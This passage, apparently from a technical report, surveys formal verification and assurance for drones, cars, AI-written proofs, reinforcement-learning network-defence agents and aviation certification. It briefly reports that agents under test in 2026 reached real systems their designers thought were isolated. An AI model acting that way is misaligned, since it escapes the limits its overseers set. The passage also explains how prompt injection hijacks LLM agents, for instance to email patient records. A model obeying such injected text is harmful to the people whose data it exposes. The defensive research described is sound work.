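Both the quadcopter and the helicopter were easy to break into at first. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) describes how the attackers, known as the red team, used the quadcopter's Wi-Fi to get into the Linux system that ran its camera. They then exploited a flaw in memory protection to reach the encryption keys and overwrote them, which let them interrupt the video and take control of the aircraft by replacing its ground station with their own. Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to cyber attack, but the red team got into its computer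 system through a USB port and took over the flight-control computer.

Another team then rebuilt the software, rewriting about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines using formal methods, according to DARPA's case study *HACMS*. The programme also used languages that rule out certain mistakes by design, so this figure doesn't mean that each line has its own proof. According to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, the quadcopter's mission computer ran seL4, with critical functions such as ground communications directly on the kernel and less important code inside a Linux virtual machine. The helicopter's high-level mission software also ran on seL4.

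The red team had six weeks to attack the rebuilt helicopter and failed. DARPA then gave the team access to the partition that ran the camera, as if the attackers had already broken in. They couldn't get out of that partition or disrupt anything beyond it. They failed again during a flight with two test pilots on board, who noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

DARPA's statement that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the partition is too strong unless it includes the assumptions about boot code, devices and hardware. One team's failure to break out in six weeks can't confirm those assumptions. The result is still impressive because the red team had taken over the same helicopter before the changes.

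DARPA's helicopter trial is less reassuring for a car that steers by camera. DARPA could give attackers control of the camera because the helicopter didn't need it to fly. In the car, an attacker confined to the camera partition can still send the perception network any image, and the network may report that the road is empty. Isolation keeps the attacker out of the braking software but doesn't ensure that the camera data is accurate. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) therefore combines seL4's isolation with a runtime monitor on a drone.

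### Proofs written by AI

This kind of verification stayed rare because writing proofs by hand took so much work. AI systems sharply reduced that work in 2025 and 2026, but progress was uneven. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* showed that language models failed to prove a representative seL4 theorem with a three-step human proof, even after several rounds of feedback from the proof assistant.

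Agents that can search a project's files, run the proof assistant and revise their work have done better. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (July 2026) reports that general programming agents such as Claude Code and Codex outperform systems built specially for proofs. *RAIN* (October 2026) reports that a specialized agent proved over 90% of the theorems it attempted in a software project published after the release of the agent's language model, at a much lower cost than general agents.

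The largest project so far is by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Theorem, a verification company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes.

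Fuzzing can't try every input. At a million tests a second, covering all inputs of just ten bytes would take about 38 billion years. Claude turned the existing fuzz tests into specifications of roughly this form:

$$\text{for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally}$$

*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that "normally" excludes crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions. Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a test calls a library, and Rocq checked them. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), which is 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof and too long for any human to review line by line.

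The proof attempts also exposed bugs that testing had missed for years. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists several, including an image decoder error that appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Claude fixed the bugs it found and proved the corrected code. Parsers such as image decoders, which convert outside data into a form the program can use, matter greatly for security because attackers can reach them directly. DARPA blames faulty parsers for a significant share of successful attacks. Verification can also catch bugs that AI systems overlook. Category Labs reports finding bugs in its work on the Monad blockchain that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed.

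This property is much weaker than seL4's functional correctness, since a decoder that turned every photograph black would satisfy it. The proofs also cover only single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, in a model of Linux. Compiling the same library for an ordinary PC produces different machine code, which the proofs don't cover.

It is less clear how much human effort remains. The company Theorem, which has a commercial interest in the result, says that translating all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean and verifying them took about two person-days, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. The textbook is a favourable case because its authors had already stated every theorem.

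AI tools can still fail on harder proofs. Fiducia's *I Spent $3,000 on Claude Trying to Prove a Theorem* describes four failed attempts and more than 3,000 compilation cycles on a proof about the Rust programming language. A student then finished the remaining cases in two days. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code completed many complex steps alone but needed a human "project manager".

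### How verified software still fails

A verified program can still have bugs if its specification is wrong or incomplete. For example, AI agents proved in Lean that the compression library lean-zip returns the original file when it decompresses a file it has compressed, for files under a gigabyte. This theorem doesn't cover malformed files that the compressor would never produce but an attacker can send.

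The specification may also describe something other than the program people run. FlashProve, an Anthropic prototype, produces cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. FlashProve's developers don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Someone has to read the Lean statements and compare them by hand.

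Other failures come from layers below the proven software. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a flaw in the update process of Caliptra that could have let unverified firmware run. Caliptra is a chip's root of trust, the part that checks software before the chip runs it. A proof about a computer's kernel is little help if an attacker can replace the software that starts the computer.

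Finally, the proof checker may be wrong, as neural network verifiers sometimes are. The proof assistant Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that programmers have written its core in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. Two independently written checkers also accepted a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that the main theorems used only three standard axioms. Reviewers of AI-written proofs should always ask for the list of axioms, because a proof assistant lets an author assume a statement without proving it, and a false assumption can be used to prove anything.

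Supporters of verification reply that such errors are fewer and easier to find. The lean-zip library offers some evidence. Bowne and Spindler (2026), in *Infosec Decoded Season 6 #27*, report that 105 million fuzzing runs found two bugs, both outside the verified code. This is only one library, and fuzzing can miss rare bugs, but the result is what one would expect if the proof worked. In seL4, about 1,540 lines of assembly and boot code need manual review, compared with millions of lines in Linux. A short list of assumptions can still include a very large one, such as the assumption that a chip with billions of transistors works correctly.

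### What the network should recognize

AI can write proofs only once someone has decided what to prove. Cade Metz makes this point about ordinary software in *Cyber Defence*, and Anthropic's bug tests show how much the specification matters. Researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known bugs and asked it to find them by informal proof. It found all 21 when they told it the rule the code was supposed to follow, but only eight when it had to work out the rule itself.

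The car's pedestrian detector has no complete specification. A proof that its code multiplies the weights correctly would still hold if those weights made the detector miss pedestrians, and a code review wouldn't catch the problem either. Fuzz tests could serve as a specification for a decoder because everyone agrees that a decoder shouldn't crash, but a set of labelled photographs gives the right answers only for those photographs.

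An AI system could formally define "pedestrian" as a program that takes pixels and returns yes or no, but someone would then have to check whether the program agrees with people about every possible image, which is the problem the definition was supposed to solve. Proofs that take less work make it practical to verify the decoder, the monitor and the fallback, but engineers still have to measure how often the detector misses someone.

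## Guarantees for agents that defend or operate computer networks

The proofs about the braking car rely on a physical limit on how far the car can move between checks. At 20 metres per second, a car travels about 2 metres in a tenth of a second, so a monitor that measures its position now can predict roughly where it will be at the next check. Computer networks have no such limit. An attacker who steals an administrator's password may go from controlling one machine to controlling all of them in a single step.

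The number of states is also a problem. If each machine is clean, infected or disconnected, 20 machines have

$$3^{20} = 3{,}486{,}784{,}401$$

joint states, or about 3.5 billion, and every further machine triples the number. A car has infinitely many possible positions, but reachability tools can enclose them in a simple shape because nearby positions behave alike. An infected printer and an infected payroll server have no such similarity, even though each differs from a clean network by one machine.

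Most of the state is hidden as well. The hospital's agent has to infer which machines are infected from alerts that may be false. Users and attackers also keep changing their behaviour, according to the 25 specialists consulted for *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026). For example, staff connect new laptops, and an attacker who learns that the agent disconnects a machine after three alerts can stop after two.

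### How researchers train and score defence agents

Researchers usually train these agents by reinforcement learning in a simulator, because learning by trial and error would do too much damage on a working network. The best-known simulator is CybORG, the basis of a series of public competitions called the CAGE challenges. According to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), the first two challenges involved a small company network and the third a network of drones.

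*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) describes the fourth challenge, from 2024. Five agents defend separate parts of a network with up to 16 machines in each subnet, while simulated users work on it and cause false alerts. An agent can analyse a machine, remove malicious software, set up a decoy, block traffic, or restore a machine to a known good state. Restoring takes five time steps and interrupts the users' work.

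The score combines all the harm in one number. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (Sandoval, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2025) lists the penalties in the second challenge. Each turn, the defender loses 0.1 points for a breached user machine, 1 for a breached server and 10 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. It also loses 1 point for restoring a machine.

An average score can hide serious failures. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a winning agent averaged −8.09 over 100 steps against one attacker. Because each step with the operational server compromised subtracts 10 points, the paper concludes that on average the server was never compromised. But the same average is possible if the server was compromised for one step in 80% of the runs.

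Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, audited the fourth challenge using its two reference defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. They reproduced both published scores but found that 40.3 of the 50.9 points between the two defenders come from a penalty that the challenge's reward tables don't list. The simulator deducts a point for every restore command, even one that it discards because the agent is still busy. Chance also affects the scores. Two runs of an identical policy differed by up to 14.9 points, while only 4.65 points separate first and second place on the leaderboard.

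Rice and colleagues then tested both defenders against a new attacker. It has the same actions as the standard attacker but prioritizes them differently, so it gains full control of machines faster, returns to those it already holds and disrupts services more often. Average losses rose about sixfold, from 187 to 1,116 points for KEEP and from 136 to 843 for H-MARL.

### Rewards, new layouts and a realistic network

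The reward affects what an agent learns to protect. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) compared the usual detailed penalties with much simpler rewards. The tests in Yawning Titan, a simple simulator, used networks of 2 to 50 machines. Agents trained on detailed penalties had an average of 6.21 compromised machines, compared with 2.00 for agents that gained a point when no machine was compromised and lost one when all were.

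The advantage was smaller in MiniCAGE, a faster version of the second challenge, where the best simple reward led to 1.29 compromised machines, compared with 1.41 under the standard penalties. In the worst 5% of cases, the simple reward led to more compromised machines than the standard penalties (3.11 compared with 2.02). Agents with the simple reward also let the attacker disrupt the operational server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 under the standard penalties. Bates and colleagues recommend simple rewards because the resulting agents kept most intrusions on unimportant user machines, but a hospital that cares mainly about its patient-record server should probably prefer the standard penalties.

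Timing mattered even more. Simulators normally let the attacker and the defender take turns in a fixed order, though real attackers don't take turns. When Bates and colleagues randomized the order in Yawning Titan, so that the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row, the average number of compromised machines under the best reward rose from 0.90 to 4.50.

A standard neural network has a fixed number of inputs, so adding one machine to a computer network can make a trained agent unusable. Dudman and Bull represent the computer network as a graph and summarize it in a fixed number of values. Their agent chooses a general action, such as restoring the most compromised machine, and a separate program finds the machine. One agent, copied to every part of the CAGE 4 network, averaged −2,048 points per episode, compared with −2,825 for standard agents and −6,650 with no defence. However, the agent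 had trained on the same parts of the network, so this doesn't show that it can defend an unfamiliar network.

Sandoval and colleagues trained an agent on one version of the CAGE 2 network and ran it, without retraining, on versions with more or fewer user machines. Its median scores were close to those of agents trained on each version, but its worst results got worse as the networks became less similar to the training network. All the versions had the same three subnets, and the attacker always used the same strategy.

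The most realistic test used a cyber range, a network of virtual machines running real operating systems. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a simulator and then let them defend 37 machines for two hours at a time. The cost combines the harm from compromised machines and from machines the defender disconnected. The table shows average costs (lower is better) with simulated users present.

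| Defender | Attacker explores widely | Attacker takes a direct route |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Fixed rule that reacts to every alert | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Learned agent | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Learned agent, trained with false and missed alerts | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| Human operators | 2,875 | 2,956 |

Training with unreliable alerts clearly helped, and the agent trained this way beat the fixed rule against both attackers. But against the direct attacker, every automated defender did worse than doing nothing, because its disconnections caused more harm than the attack did. The human results come from only five people. Against the direct attacker, they allowed slightly more damage than the best agent, but lost only 815 points by disconnecting machines, compared with the agent's 4,157.

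All these results are measurements, not proofs, and the sixfold losses in CAGE 4 show that they may be a poor guide to performance against another attacker. Rice and colleagues know of no production network defended by an agent that learned its responses through reinforcement learning.

### Limits on actions and claims about outcomes

Some claims about a defence agent can still be proved. Suppose an agent protects the network of a chemical plant, and the operator requires that it never isolate the safety controller, the computer that shuts the plant down in an emergency. The operator can enforce this rule without the agent having to learn it, by giving the firewall's password only to a small gateway program that receives the agent's requests and rejects the forbidden ones.

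Let $F$ be the set of forbidden commands, $\pi(h)$ the agent's request after it has seen the history $h$, and $G$ the gateway. The guarantee is

$$G(\pi(h)) \notin F \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{ and every history } h$$

As with a car's runtime monitor, the proof doesn't depend on the learned component. It only has to cover $G$, which may be a few dozen lines of code, and it holds even if an attacker supplies every input to the agent.

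The guarantee still depends on assumptions about the network. The list of protected machines must be correct, even after someone replaces a controller or gives it a new address. The rule against isolating a controller must cover indirect effects, because disconnecting the switch in front of the controller also isolates it. A better gateway therefore works out which machines could still communicate after a command, and rejects the command if a controller would lose a connection it needs.

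Finally, the agent must have no way around the gateway. Such assumptions can fail. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found that agents under test had reached real systems that their designers had assumed were isolated.

Action limits can also help an attacker. If the agent may never disconnect the safety controller, an intruder who gets into it is safe from the agent, so a person must be able to respond instead. Limiting the agent to three disconnected machines also limits the disconnections an attacker can cause by forging alerts, but it prevents the agent from containing an infection that has reached ten machines.

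A gateway can't enforce the hospital's other requirement, that no infection spreads past three machines, because the attacker's actions don't pass through it. Proving this kind of claim about outcomes requires a model of the attacker.

### Model checking an attack graph

An attack graph is one such model. Its nodes describe what the attacker controls, and its edges are the steps that lead from one node to another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intruder must get from an office computer to a file server, then to an administrator's account, and finally to the patient records. If each of the three stages succeeds with probability 0.4, independently of the others, and a failure ends the attack, the intruder reaches the records with probability

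$$0.4^3 = 0.064$$

For larger graphs, engineers use a probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates the probability of an event in a model that contains both chance and choices. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey, explains that security models usually treat the attacker's actions as choices and use probabilities for everything random. The checker then finds the attacker's best strategy. If $p(s)$ is the highest probability of reaching the records from state $s$, it solves

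$$p(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, p(s')$$

where $a$ is an action available to the attacker, $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that it leads to state $s'$, and $p$ is 1 at the records and 0 once the attack has failed. The result is a bound on every attacker in the model, including one who plans several steps ahead.

Now suppose the hospital forgot about a maintenance connection and left it out of the graph. An intruder can use it to go from the office computer to a technician's laptop and then to the patient records. This route has only two stages, neither shared with the first route, so it succeeds with probability $0.4^2 = 0.16$. The attacker takes it, and the true risk is two and a half times the proven bound of 0.064, even though that bound was correct for the graph the checker received.

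The bound depends just as much on the other assumptions. If the attacker can try each stage three times, each stage succeeds with probability $1 - 0.6^3 = 0.784$, and the three-stage route succeeds with probability 0.48. If each stage succeeds with probability 0.5 instead of 0.4, the original bound nearly doubles, from 0.064 to 0.125.

The model becomes a game when the defender can also make choices. Suppose the hospital has one decoy, which reduces the attacker's success rate at a single stage from 0.4 to 0.1. Placing it on the three-stage route lowers the attacker's probability of success there to 0.016, while placing it on the two-stage route lowers the probability there to 0.04. If the attacker can see where the decoy is, the hospital should protect the shorter route, and the attacker will take the longer one and succeed with probability 0.064.

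If the decoy is invisible, the hospital can do better by choosing its place at random. Let $q$ be the probability that it protects the shorter route. The attacker's chances are then

$$\text{short route: } 0.16 - 0.12q \qquad\qquad \text{long route: } 0.016 + 0.048q$$

These are equal when $q = 6/7$, and the attacker then succeeds with probability 0.057 on either route. Knowing the whole strategy, including $q$, doesn't help the attacker as long as the decoy's actual position stays secret. *Probabilistic Obstruction Temporal Logic* (2024) offers a formal language for such questions and illustrates it on a four-state attack graph in which the defender can deploy countermeasures.

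### A certificate for a five-machine network

Engineers who don't trust the probabilities can leave them out and ask whether the defender can always prevent a violation. Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, did this for a network with a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. Each machine is clean, secretly compromised, known to be compromised, isolated or destroyed. The attacker and the defender take turns, and the attacker may attempt to destroy a machine at most twice. The defender must ensure that the database and the backup server are never both compromised or destroyed, and that at least three machines stay in operation.

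The model has 150,000 states, counting whose turn it is and the counters for the rules. Of these, 100,000 already count as violations. Like the calculation for a car's shield, this one removes unsafe states in rounds, but it also removes every state from which the attacker can move to an unsafe one. After four rounds, 23,730 states remain, including the starting state, so the defender can meet the requirement forever against any attacker who follows the rules. The calculation also produces a shield for the defender.

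Hsain and Almuhammadi then varied the network, and the starting state stayed safe every time, even when the attacker could destroy machines without limit. The certificate therefore doesn't depend on such a limit. But networks with the same verdict could differ greatly in how many machines stayed clean. They trained an attacker and a defender against each other inside the shield. On average, only 22.7% of machines were clean when nearly all machines were connected to each other, compared with 80.7% in the original network without a forgotten remote-access link. The two cases differed by only 548 safe states.

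The certificate has a serious weakness for real networks because it assumes that both players see the complete state. The shield therefore uses information about secretly compromised machines that, according to the model, the defender doesn't have. A real agent would have to guess which machines are compromised, and a wrong guess could lead it to pick an unsafe action. The requirement also counts an isolated database as safe, so a hospital would need another rule to keep its records available.

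The other obstacle is size, since the same construction would have about $4.6\times10^{15}$ states with 20 machines. Engineers can group similar machines, but must then show that the grouped model doesn't leave out any attack.

Shields also need to know the probabilities of each action's possible outcomes. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement by estimating the probabilities from samples and guarding against the worst values consistent with the data. The resulting shields guarantee safety with high confidence. But an attacker who changes tactics also changes the probabilities, and the old samples no longer support the guarantee.

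### Threshold policies

When the state is hidden, a different kind of proof still exists for some simple policies. Suppose the hospital's agent assigns a 0.1% probability to a machine being infected. An infected machine causes an alert in 60% of time intervals and a clean one in 5%, so each alert multiplies the odds of infection by 12. The probability is 1.2% after one alert and 12.6% after two in a row. If the penalty is 10 points for disconnecting a machine and 100 for leaving an infection alone, the agent should disconnect the machine once the probability exceeds 10%, which happens after the second alert.

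This treats the decision as a single choice, but in practice the agent can also wait for more evidence, which changes the threshold. Hammar and Stadler (2022), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, proved that under certain conditions the best policy still uses a threshold, so the agent only has to learn the threshold. That makes the policy much easier to inspect than a large neural network.

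The proof shows that no other policy has a lower expected cost in the model, but even the best policy may fail often, so the network may still be unsafe. The result also depends on how the attacker behaves. If an intruder causes alerts in only 5% of intervals, the normal rate for a clean machine, the agent can't use alerts to tell the infected machine from a clean one. Treating the attacker as a second player, as in the decoy example, accounts for some changes in the attacker's behavior, but only those that use the actions and alerts in the model.

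### Language-model agents

Agents built on language models can already do some of a network operator's work. In *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026), a team of such agents proposes a defence against a known attack, writes the commands for the firewall or router, and reviews them. The system then replays the attack on an emulated network that runs the manufacturers' real software. In a study of 1,782 attempts, 46.7% of the team's changes hindered the attack and kept the network connected, compared with 10.7% for a single agent with the same model and tools.

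These figures are measurements too, and Frydman and colleagues exclude attackers who adapt to the new defence. Their connectivity check is one test message inside the network and one web request, so a change could pass and still cut off the patient records. Sensibly, a person has to carry out any deployment on a real network.

Language models add a new weakness because they receive instructions and data as the same stream of text. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions in a log, an email or a web page that the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Training makes these attacks less likely to succeed, but testing can't rule out that some wording will still work. Several research groups therefore assume that the model can be fooled and limit the consequences.

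Permissions are the simplest limit on an agent. An agent that can't change firewall rules won't open a port, whatever text it reads. But permissions apply to one action at a time. If an agent may read patient records and send email, an injected instruction could make it email the records to a stranger, even though each action is allowed on its own.

Information-flow control also tracks where data came from. Every piece of data has two labels, one for whether an untrusted source influenced it and one for who may read it. When a program combines data, the result is untrusted if any part was, and only people allowed to read every part may read it. Before each action, the program compares the labels with a policy. An email that contains a patient record can then go to hospital staff but not to an outside address. In its strictest form, the guarantee about untrusted data is

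$$A(t,u) = A(t,u') \quad \text{for all } u, u'$$

where $t$ is the trusted input, $u$ and $u'$ are any two versions of the untrusted input, and $A$ is the resulting list of sensitive actions. An attacker who controls only $u$ can't influence those actions at all. The proof concerns the program that handles the labels, so it doesn't require any assumption about how the language model reacts to text.

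*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) applies this idea in a system called CaMeL. One language model receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program. A second model reads the untrusted data but can't use tools. A conventional interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the policy before every tool call. An injected instruction may change a value but can't add a step to the program. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as handling email and making bank transfers, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

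Writing the whole program in advance is awkward when the next step depends on what the agent finds. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which plans one step at a time. It stores untrusted content in variables hidden from the planning model and lets a separate model answer narrow questions about that content. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) collects several such designs. In the most restrictive one, the model only picks an action from a fixed list and never receives the result.

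None of these designs guarantees that the content an agent reads is true. If an attacker's email contains false information, the agent's summary may repeat it, and a person may act on it. The policy can also be wrong, and users who have to approve too many exceptions may stop reading them. Information can leak indirectly, for example through how long a task takes.

The strictest guarantee is also unsuitable for the hospital's defence agent, which has to react to logs that an attacker may have written. If untrusted data could never influence a disconnection, the agent could not respond to an infection. The designer has to allow some influence but can restrict it to a narrow channel. For example, a model without tools could read the logs and output only "yes" or "no" to indicate whether a particular machine is infected. A fixed program would then disconnect up to three machines marked "yes",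 but never the patient-record server.

An attacker who completely controls the model's answers can then disconnect three ordinary machines, or stop the agent from disconnecting any. The attacker can't make the agent open a firewall port, send out a file or cut off the patient records. The designer can prove this from the fixed program and its permissions, but has to measure how often the model's answers are right.

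## Assembling and judging the certificate

Each method described so far produces a separate piece of evidence, such as a proof about a network, an error rate or a record from a monitor. An assurance case connects these pieces to one overall claim. It divides the claim into smaller ones until evidence directly supports each of them, and it records every assumption at the step that depends on it.

Engineers often draw the case in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses differently shaped boxes for claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions. Farrell and colleagues describe its use for the pipe-following underwater robot. The robot's developers also used bowtie diagrams, which put a dangerous event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right.

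Every assumption needs a test before deployment, a monitor during operation, or both. For a cruise controller like the one in the reachability competition, the list might begin like this:

| Assumption | Test before deployment | Monitor in operation | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car responds to commands as modelled | track tests on wet roads and slopes | compare predicted and measured acceleration | increase the gap, then return control to the driver |
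| Distance and speed readings stay within a stated error | calibration on whole drives | compare radar and camera | act on the shortest plausible distance |
| The car in front brakes no harder than modelled | traffic records | estimate its deceleration | emergency braking |
| The drive starts in a state the proof covers | none, since it depends on traffic | check gap and speeds | refuse to switch on |
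| The car runs the network that engineers verified | compare the two versions' outputs | check a digital fingerprint of the weights | refuse to switch on |

Zheng and colleagues point out that a monitor can detect a broken assumption only if the software exposes the relevant quantity, such as the uncertainty of a measured distance. No monitor can observe how much an attacker knows, which is another reason to assume that the attacker knows everything.

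The monitors need testing too. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for capturing space debris. Researchers wrote 20 requirements for the arm and then deliberately introduced faults. The monitors detected injected faults, but the experiments showed that the limits of the physical hardware could interfere with requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation.

### Auditing the cruise control proof

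An auditor can work through a finished certificate with seven questions:

1. What property does it claim, and for how long?
2. Which starting states and operating conditions does it cover?
3. What can the attacker see, change and choose?
4. Does the claim hold in every case, or with what probability and confidence?
5. Which tool produced each result, and in which version and mode?
6. Who checked the results, the model and the assumptions?
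7. Which changes make the certificate void?

In the competition's cruise control proof, four tools showed that a car keeps its required gap for five seconds. This example is a good exercise because the proof itself seems sound.

The property is weak because a car that stops on an empty motorway still keeps its gap, so the certificate needs a second claim about needless braking. The five-second time limit is a bigger problem. Engineers could extend the proof indefinitely by reapplying it if every final state were also a permitted starting state. Here the car in front starts at about 32 metres per second and slows to about 23, so the final states fall outside the starting set. The designer needs either a proof for a much larger starting set or an invariant.

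The operating conditions are also narrow. Each car's initial speed varies by only 0.2 metres per second, and the car in front brakes at about 2 metres per second squared. In an emergency, it might brake at 8. From the least favourable starting state, the controlled car would then hit it after about 4.7 seconds if it held its speed. The network may well react in time, but the proof doesn't cover braking this hard.

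The vehicle model also leaves out slopes. On a 10% downhill gradient, a car that would otherwise hold its speed gains almost 5 metres per second in five seconds. In the worst case, this makes the gap smaller than required unless the network corrects for it. Engineers can add a range of slopes to the model and rerun the tools.

The model also omits sensors and attackers, so the network receives the exact distance and speeds. Since the original proof took only seconds, engineers could easily attempt it again, allowing an error of up to 1 metre in every distance reading. A successful proof would also cover an attacker who can falsify the distance by up to 1 metre, but not one who makes the radar lose the other car.

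The result holds for every permitted state, so it involves no probability within the model. The only probability comes from the measured error rate of the real car's sensors.

Agreement between four tools that represent sets differently is good evidence against a bug in any one of them. But all four analysed the same benchmark, so an error in its equations would affect them all. Someone who didn't write the model should therefore rederive the equations from the vehicle's documentation and check them against measurements.

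Finally, the car's computer may produce different commands from the network that the tools analysed. Suppose it stores acceleration commands between −3 and 2 metres per second squared as one of 256 values. Rounding then changes a command by up to 0.01, and rounding the network's weights may change it more. As with a network on its own, the remedy is a proof with a margin, such as one that covers every command within 0.05 of the original network's.

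### What aviation authorities accept

Aviation has some of the most detailed rules for this kind of evidence. Authorities assign each airborne function a design assurance level according to the harm its failure could cause. Level A covers catastrophic failures, D minor ones, and E those with no effect on safety. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will initially accept no learned components at levels A or B. EASA also requires offline supervised learning, in which developers train the network on labelled examples and finish training it before it flies.

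In its guidance, EASA asks developers for "learning assurance", which is evidence that they have found and corrected errors in the data and the training. They must show that the data suit the operating domain, test the network on independent data, and give a numerical bound on how well it generalizes to new inputs. They must also show that moving the network to the aircraft's computer doesn't degrade it. For early projects, EASA applies this guidance case by case through special conditions.

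EASA is still preparing binding rules. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, covers AI that assists people or works with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA extended its guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, including operations in which the human user may not be present.

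EUROCAE and SAE are jointly writing the planned industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It adds a development process for learned components to the existing standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but that month's EUROCAE (2026) annual report still listed it as under development. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the working group couldn't agree on guidance for A and B. Guidance on attackers is at an even earlier stage, as EUROCAE gives a target date of December 2026 for a separate report on information security for aviation AI.

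The restriction to levels C and D roughly matches what testing can show. Rules for large aircraft typically allow a major failure, the kind associated with level C, about once in 100,000 flight hours. Showing this with 99% confidence takes 460,000 failure-free hours, or about six months with 100 test systems running continuously. Level B corresponds to about one failure in 10 million hours, and showing that would take the same 100 systems more than 50 years. Bezzecchi and colleagues give two more general reasons for EASA's caution: limited operating experience and a lack of accepted assurance methods.

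The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started from individual projects instead of a general framework. Its 2024 roadmap limits initial approvals to "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, as opposed to "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. The roadmap recommends starting with functions that can do little harm. Applicants and the FAA agree on the evidence in an issue paper, which settles how a particular novel design can comply with existing rules.

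The FAA is also concerned that ED-324 emphasizes the development process over the finished network. The agency wants evidence about the deployed network's precision, behaviour inside and outside its operating domain, expected error, confidence, sensitivity to input changes, and data coverage. A network verifier could prove a limit on sensitivity, but expected error has to be estimated from data.

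### The first learned functions

Collins Aerospace has taken a small learned function furthest through the FAA's process. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot and uses a compact neural network in place of a slower conventional algorithm. The FAA classified the function at level D and approved an issue paper on how Collins could show compliance. Kyle Ford of Collins said the company had worked with the FAA for over a year and had chosen the function to test the certification path, not to add a new capability (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*).

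The agreement covers only cases where the pilot makes the decision, the network doesn't learn in flight, and a bad suggestion should do little harm. Approval of a means of compliance also isn't approval to install the equipment in a particular aircraft.

According to AOPA, the US pilots' association, no safety-critical AI had been certified in civil aviation by October 2025. The company Daedalean was then seeking FAA and EASA approval for a system that detects other aircraft by camera. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, had said an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026. That was a forecast, so an auditor should ask for the approval document itself.

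### Where a proof may replace tests

For conventional airborne software, a supplement to DO-178C called DO-333 lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. They still have to test on the target hardware, partly because the analysis may use an incorrect model of the processor.

Learned components have no equivalent general permission yet. EASA and Collins examined the possibility in *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a study of formal methods for learning assurance, particularly for neural networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe formal analysis of networks as one of several methods that authorities are exploring as acceptable evidence. They also mention that robustness guarantees could help establish the generalization bound that EASA requires.

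A robustness proof alone can't supply that bound, because generalization concerns new inputs. An applicant has a better case for replacing tests when the input range is small and well defined. A network that recommends altitudes from a few numbers is a good candidate, because a verifier might check every permitted combination of weight, temperature and altitude. The case is weak for detecting aircraft in camera images because, like pedestrian detection, that task has no complete specification.

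### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

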